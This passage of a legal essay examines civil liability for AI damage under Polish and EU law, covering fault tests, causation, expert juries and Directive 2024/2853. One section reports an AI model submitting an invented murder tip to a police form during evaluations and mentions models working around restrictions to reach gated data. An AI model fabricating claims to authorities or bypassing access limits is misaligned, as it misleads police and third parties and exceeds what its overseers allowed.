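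Księżak and Wojtczak justify treating a departure from the declared function as intentional by comparing it to bad faith, since the entry misled people who relied on it. The result is odd when an AI is hacked. If a thief takes over the delivery robot in Łódź and drives it through a shop window, the robot counts as having acted with intent, although only the thief intended the damage. This looks like the stretching of old concepts that Księżak and Wojtczak warn against.

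Negligence raises a different difficulty, because a single error doesn't show that an AI fell short of its registered accuracy. Suppose the diagnostic AI from the earlier example is registered as 98% accurate and misdiagnoses a patient. At that rate, 20 misdiagnoses in every 1,000 patients are expected, so the patient would need figures for many other patients to show that the AI did worse. The authors leave such proof to experts and to reports from whoever runs the register, but they don't explain how a declared rate applies to one case. Taken literally, their test would prevent the patient from recovering anything from the AI, and their rule for users would rule out recovery from the doctor who relied on it. The patient would depend on strict liability, which the authors do want for most damage that an AI itself has to pay for.

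Producers could also declare a low accuracy so that their systems would meet it more easily. Under the proposal, administrative law would set limits for each entry to prevent this.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A recent incident is a useful case on which to try the test, though Księżak and Wojtczak have not applied it there and might do so differently. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled it in, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the incident among cases with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic had told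 the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police complained that Anthropic took far too long to detect and report the incident.

No register of the proposed kind exists, so the model's entry is hypothetical. If it read "carries out tasks on web pages", filling in a form would be part of the model's function. The presumption against intent would then stand, even though a person who invented a memory for the police would be lying. The model would probably be negligent, because it did the task improperly. Neither exception applies, because Anthropic could have forbidden form submissions or used copies of the pages, and the police did nothing to cause the error.

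If the entry read "carries out test tasks without contacting outsiders", a claimant could argue that sending tips to the police was a different function. Anthropic's statement that the model should not have submitted the form might count as the author's confirmation. The same act would then be intentional. The outcome depends on how broadly somebody words the entry, and for a general-purpose model any accurate wording will be broad. The test was designed for narrow AI with a precisely determined function, so it fits Claude Haiku 4.5 badly.

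Finding the AI at fault would also achieve little here. The authors hold that an AI can be culpable without causing damage, and they suggest that its contractual partner might end the contract after losing trust in it, but the Philadelphia police had no such contract. If the tip had led to the arrest of an innocent person, that person could have argued that Anthropic was careless in giving a model access to live websites with incomplete instructions, and would not have needed to show that the model was at fault.

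### Who pays, and who disappears from view

An AI can pay compensation only if somebody has given it money or let it keep what it earns. Księżak and Wojtczak mention property that the AI owns, and suggest linking the register to compulsory insurance. The operator or producer is likely to bear much of the cost in both cases. Suppose the delivery robot has cover of 60,000 złoty and the pedestrian's damage is 100,000. If the courier company must pay the remaining 40,000, making the robot liable has changed little. If the company doesn't have to pay, the pedestrian bears the loss and the company has gained something like a shareholder's limited liability. Księżak and Wojtczak say that holding humans liable for an AI with its own legal subjectivity may be an "unnecessary injustice", which suggests that the company would not have to pay. That would be acceptable only if the compulsory cover were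 high enough for serious injuries.

The legal scholar Daria Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects to treating AI as an agent. People choose a system's model, its training data and the way it learns, so its output results from human decisions even when no human is present. Kim therefore calls the harm "AI-mediated". Human control is spread over many people, and the court must find out which of them mattered. Kim would hold professional developers and operators to the standard of experts in their field. Talking about autonomous machines may lead lawmakers to underestimate how much people can do to prevent harm, and may lead courts to fail to hold the responsible person liable.

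Part of Kim's argument doesn't apply to Księżak and Wojtczak, who don't claim that an AI has a will of its own. Kim also argues that a machine learning system cannot violate its constraints and instructions. That is true of mathematical constraints, but an instruction in plain English is a weaker constraint. The Anthropic report describes Claude models working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Still, the Philadelphia case supports Kim's main worry. Human decisions explain most of what went wrong, including the live internet connection, the gap in the instructions and the slow detection. A court that began by asking whether the model was negligent might examine those decisions late or not at all.

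### When a brain and an AI decide together

Both approaches assume that one can tell the human from the machine, which is impossible with the brain implants that Księżak discusses in his book on cyborg law. The law would have to settle who acted before it could judge intent, good faith or due diligence. He adds that an implant might prompt a decision without the person being aware of it. The problem becomes harder still if the AI has legal autonomy, which he thinks is inevitable in the longer term.

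Suppose a surgeon with such an implant cuts an artery. The freedom to override that Hacker and colleagues demand would not help a surgeon who never noticed a recommendation. Księżak and Wojtczak's rules would excuse the surgeon for relying on a certified system, and would treat the implant as negligent only if it performed worse than stated in its register entry. But measuring the implant's performance would require separating its contribution from the surgeon's, and Księżak offers no test for doing so.

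## Causation, proof and the EU's liability reform

The surgeon's implant is an extreme case of a common problem. Under both strict and fault-based liability, an injured person must connect the damage to something the defendant did or is responsible for, and an AI system can make that connection very hard to see.

The pedestrian in Łódź can easily connect her broken leg to the courier company's robot. But she must trace the swerve to a defect to hold the manufacturer liable, or to a particular mistake to hold a careless developer liable. Sometimes even connecting the damage to the system is hard. If a diagnostic AI overlooks a patient's tumour, the patient has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference, even under strict liability.

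### Why AI systems are opaque

In *Liability of AI*, the eleventh chapter of their 2023 book, Księżak and Wojtczak question lawyers' frequent description of AI systems as "black boxes", a term from behavioural psychology that originally described the human mind. They think that people can in theory explain what an AI system did, but that the system may be too complex or its owner may keep the relevant information confidential. Making a system explainable also costs money, and even a good explanation may be intelligible only to highly qualified specialists.

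These obstacles need different remedies. A court can order a firm to reveal a trade secret, but disclosure does not make a complex network simpler. Even with complete records, the pedestrian's lawyer may need an expert to interpret them. If the expert cannot explain why the robot swerved either, the law has to settle who bears the loss.

Wojtczak and Księżak (2021), in *Causation in Civil Law and the Problems of Transparency in AI*, called for lawyers to rethink the concept of causation. However, most of the remedies they discuss keep the existing concept and change who has to prove causation, to what standard, and before whom.

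### Records and the burden of proof

Księżak and Wojtczak quote at length from a 2019 report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission. The group wanted producers to build logging into their products where records would be essential to establish whether a risk had materialised, if this was feasible and proportionate. If the records did not exist, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume the fact that the victim needed the records to prove. An operator who had to pay because of this presumption could recover the money from the producer who had left out the logging.

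Logs are better evidence of what happened than of why it happened. A court could use them to establish that the robot detected the pushchair and that the employee sent no command, but still not know why the software made the robot swerve left. That would be enough for many claims, since the court mainly needs to know whose product or conduct caused the accident.

The group also proposed reversing the burden of proving causation, fault or a defect when a firm had broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where there were several possible causes, a court could add together the probabilities of those attributable to one party. For example, there might be a 30% chance that the robot's sensor failed, 25% that its navigation software did, 25% that the courier company missed an update and 20% that a stranger jammed the signal. If the manufacturer supplied both the sensor and the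 software, its share is 55%, above the 50% that the group gives as an example of a threshold. This would count in favour of making the manufacturer disprove its responsibility. If it could not, it would presumably owe the full amount, whereas under the PETL it would owe 55%.

Polish courts already relax the proof of causation in medical cases. In a judgment of 30 April 2021 (V CSKP 44/21), which Księżak and Wojtczak quote, the Supreme Court accepted that a patient may be unable to prove every step between a medical error and an injury. A high degree of probability is enough. If there are several possible causes, one of them must be overwhelmingly probable.

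The analogy with medicine is good, but the formula would not help the pedestrian in the example, because none of the four causes is overwhelmingly probable. Judges in medical cases can also draw on long clinical experience of which errors lead to which injuries, while nobody has comparable experience of a recently released navigation model.

Incident reports might help claimants prove causation. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, once they had established that the AI was the cause or was reasonably likely to be. Księżak and Wojtczak point out that a provider who reports an incident concedes that link, or at least its likelihood, so a claimant could use the report in court. Providers' lawyers may therefore be slow to conclude that a link is likely.

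### Certificates and a jury of experts

Wojtczak and Księżak's own proposals from 2021 go further. Under one of them, the state would certify or register each AI system in a safety class, and the rules for proving causation would depend on that class. They do not specify how. Perhaps a court would presume that a system in a low safety class caused the damage, while a claimant would have to prove causation for a system in a high one. This proposal has the same weakness as the declared accuracy in their register, because a general rating cannot establish what a particular robot did on a particular occasion.

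Their more original idea is to have a jury of sworn experts decide whether the AI caused the damage. Historically, lay juries let society supervise the courts and protected citizens from arbitrary power. Księżak and Wojtczak argue that a lay decision about an AI system would now be arbitrary, because neither an ordinary juror nor a judge can understand how the system works. They think the law should leave such facts to people who can understand it, so that the parties are treated equally.

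Księżak and Wojtczak also expect experts to reason better together than against each other. At present, rival experts try to persuade a judge, whereas expert jurors would discuss the evidence among themselves to find the truth. They concede that judges cope well with difficult medical and technical cases, but consider AI's opacity a much greater and growing problem. Experts are more likely than a judge to find out who was responsible. A judge who cannot identify the cause may simply divide liability among everyone who might be responsible.

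This is convincing where the obstacle is a lack of expertise. But if the system is opaque even to specialists, the jurors can only estimate probabilities, as in the example with four causes. Somebody must then decide what probability is enough to make a firm pay, and engineers have no special authority on that legal question.

Finding independent jurors is also a problem. Many of the people who understand a new AI system well work for the firm that built it, for a competitor, or for a university department that one of them funds. Excluding them all could leave very few jurors. Księżak and Wojtczak admit that recruiting objective experts may be difficult, and suggest that an AI might one day take over the role, but the court would then rely on a second opaque system to explain the first. They also overlook that when experts openly disagree, each side has a reason to expose the other expert's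 bias, which might go unnoticed in a closed jury room.

The jury would also be expensive. If five experts each spent 30 hours on the pedestrian's case at 300 złoty an hour, the bill would be 45,000 złoty for a claim worth 100,000. The parties might save some of what they now spend on their own experts, but the cost would be hard to justify for smaller claims unless the state paid it.

The right to a court leaves some room for experts to decide the facts. The Polish Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee a hearing before an independent and impartial court, but neither reserves fact-finding for professional judges. The Constitution also lets citizens take part in the administration of justice, and lay judges sit in some Polish labour and family cases. It is harder to ensure that the losing party can find out why it lost. Common law juries normally give no reasons,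 and Księżak and Wojtczak do not say whether their experts would have to. A judge sitting with two technically qualified lay judges would keep much of the benefit of expert fact-finding and could write a judgment that a higher court can check.

### The 2022 proposals

The Commission took a more cautious approach. On 28 September 2022 it proposed a new Product Liability Directive to replace the 1985 directive, and an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims.

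The product liability draft made software a product and covered the loss of data not used professionally. Under both drafts, a claimant with a plausible case could ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. Both also contained rebuttable presumptions. In product cases, a court could presume that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In fault cases, it could presume that a defendant who disobeyed a disclosure order had breached the duty of care. The Commission insisted that none of this reversed the burden of proof.

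The AI Liability Directive also contained a presumption of causation. It linked the defendant's fault only to what the AI system did or failed to do, as Bieda, Flisak and colleagues explain in *O potrzebie dostosowania pozaumownej odpowiedzialności cywilnej do sztucznej inteligencji* (2024). *Liability of AI* describes it too broadly, as linking the fault to the damage. If the courier company had negligently missed an update, the court could have presumed that this led to the swerve. The pedestrian would still have had to establish the negligence and prove that the swerve injured her.

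Księżak and Wojtczak thought some of these changes went in the right direction and others were counterproductive. They predicted that the many conditions and exceptions could make trials longer and far more complicated than the Commission intended. They did not go through the conditions one by one.

Bieda and colleagues, ten Polish lawyers, assessed the AI Liability Directive in a study that began as an analysis for a conservative group in the European Parliament, and their overall verdict was negative. A court could order disclosure only for high-risk systems, although other systems also keep logs and can be just as opaque. The claimant first had to make every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation applied only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link, a test they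 considered vague and wanted to delete. For high-risk systems, the defendant could defeat the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonably easy access to evidence and expertise. They warned that this made no allowance for claimants who could not afford an expert, and noted that a suitable one may be hard to find at any price, an objection that applies with more force to a jury.

Księżak and Wojtczak also noticed that the draft left out cases in which an AI advised a person who then made the decision. Firms might therefore insert a fictitious human step to escape the presumption. They expect human oversight to become a ritual anyway, and this exception would have given firms a financial reason to maintain the ritual.

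These details support the prediction of longer trials, since the parties can argue about each condition before they reach the accident itself. But Bieda and colleagues also feared that companies would pose as future claimants to obtain a competitor's secrets. They suggested requiring proof that a claimant was really preparing a lawsuit, which would add yet another condition, as it is hard to protect both secrets and victims without adding steps. They also complained that the Commission had not fully analysed simpler alternatives, such as reversing the burden of proof altogether, strict liability for all damage caused by AI, or a compensation fund.

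### What became law

The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025. Kubera, in *Odpowiedzialność za szkody wynikające z działania systemów sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), attributes the directive's failure to a lack of consensus, pressure from technology firms and growing support for deregulation. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to national rules, and standards of proof differ between countries.

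The other proposal became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market from that date on, so a robot that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2029.

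Software is now a product however the customer receives it, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to continue learning, its interaction with other products and its cybersecurity. The producer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale from software, updates or a lack of safety updates, if these are under its control. It can still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but must now prove this for the whole time it controlled the product.

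A claimant with a plausible case can obtain disclosure of evidence. The court presumes a defect if the producer refuses to disclose evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Kubera points out that the directive's only example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, which gives little guidance on digital products.

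Poland's Civil Law Codification Commission, which advises the justice minister, drafted the implementing bill, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (Komisja Kodyfikacyjna Prawa Cywilnego, 2026). The bill appeared on 27 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Bill implementing the new EU Directive on liability for defective products* (2026). It would replace article 449¹ of the Civil Code and the articles that follow, and add a separate procedure for these claims.

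The directive requires courts to presume a defect or causation if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. According to the official reasons for the bill, gov.pl's *Uzasadnienie*, a presumption in Polish law infers one fact from another, not from its own probability, so the bill lowers the standard of proof instead. The claimant only has to make the fact credible. The producer must then prove the opposite, after the court has warned it and given it time to respond. The *Uzasadnienie* compares this to existing practice in medical cases, a comparison Księżak and Wojtczak also drew from the Supreme Court's judgment.

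The bill is due to take effect on 9 December 2026. In August, the newspaper report *AI, zegarek czy opaska monitorująca wprowadzi w błąd?* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) left open whether Poland would meet the deadline, and in early October the law was still a draft. If Poland is late, claimants cannot rely on the directive directly against a private manufacturer, because directives bind states. Polish courts would have to interpret the old articles in line with the directive as far as their wording allows, but those articles cover movable things, and a downloaded program is hard to describe as one.

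### What the new rules solve

The directive settles the old doubt about whether software is a product and lets people claim compensation for lost private data, two of the points that Księżak and Wojtczak raised. It also addresses several causes of opacity. Courts can order firms to disclose confidential evidence, though they must protect trade secrets. The Polish bill lets a judge order a firm to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which Bieda and colleagues had asked for in the other directive. When a system is too complex for anyone to explain, the lower standard of proof helps the claimant. The cost of experts remains a problem, because a claimant may still need one to make the claim of a defect credible.

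The Polish bill only partly resolves the concern about long trials. It does not require claimants to ask the defendant for evidence before going to court, and it does not distinguish high-risk systems from others. But a defendant can dispute whether the claim is plausible, appeal against a disclosure order and deny that proof is excessively difficult. Even the drafters are unsure how to interpret the condition that the difficulty must exist "despite" disclosure. In the reasons published on gov.pl, they favour the view that the claimant need only have requested disclosure, but they leave the final answer to the EU Court of Justice.

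The new rules also cover medically recognised psychological harm. *Biegły oceni, czy korzystanie z AI doprowadziło do depresji* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reports that claims against the makers of chatbots will be hard to prove and will depend on court experts. A complete log of the conversations would not settle such a case, because the claimant's depression may have had other causes. The court would need psychiatrists to assess those causes, since expertise in software would not help it decide.

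The AI Liability Directive was meant to fill the largest gap. The new product rules protect only natural persons and do not cover purely financial losses, such as the profits an investor expected from a faulty trading program. They also do not help a claimant who alleges that somebody used a sound product carelessly. If the pedestrian sues the courier company for poor maintenance, she has to hope the court will treat her as leniently as the Supreme Court treats patients.
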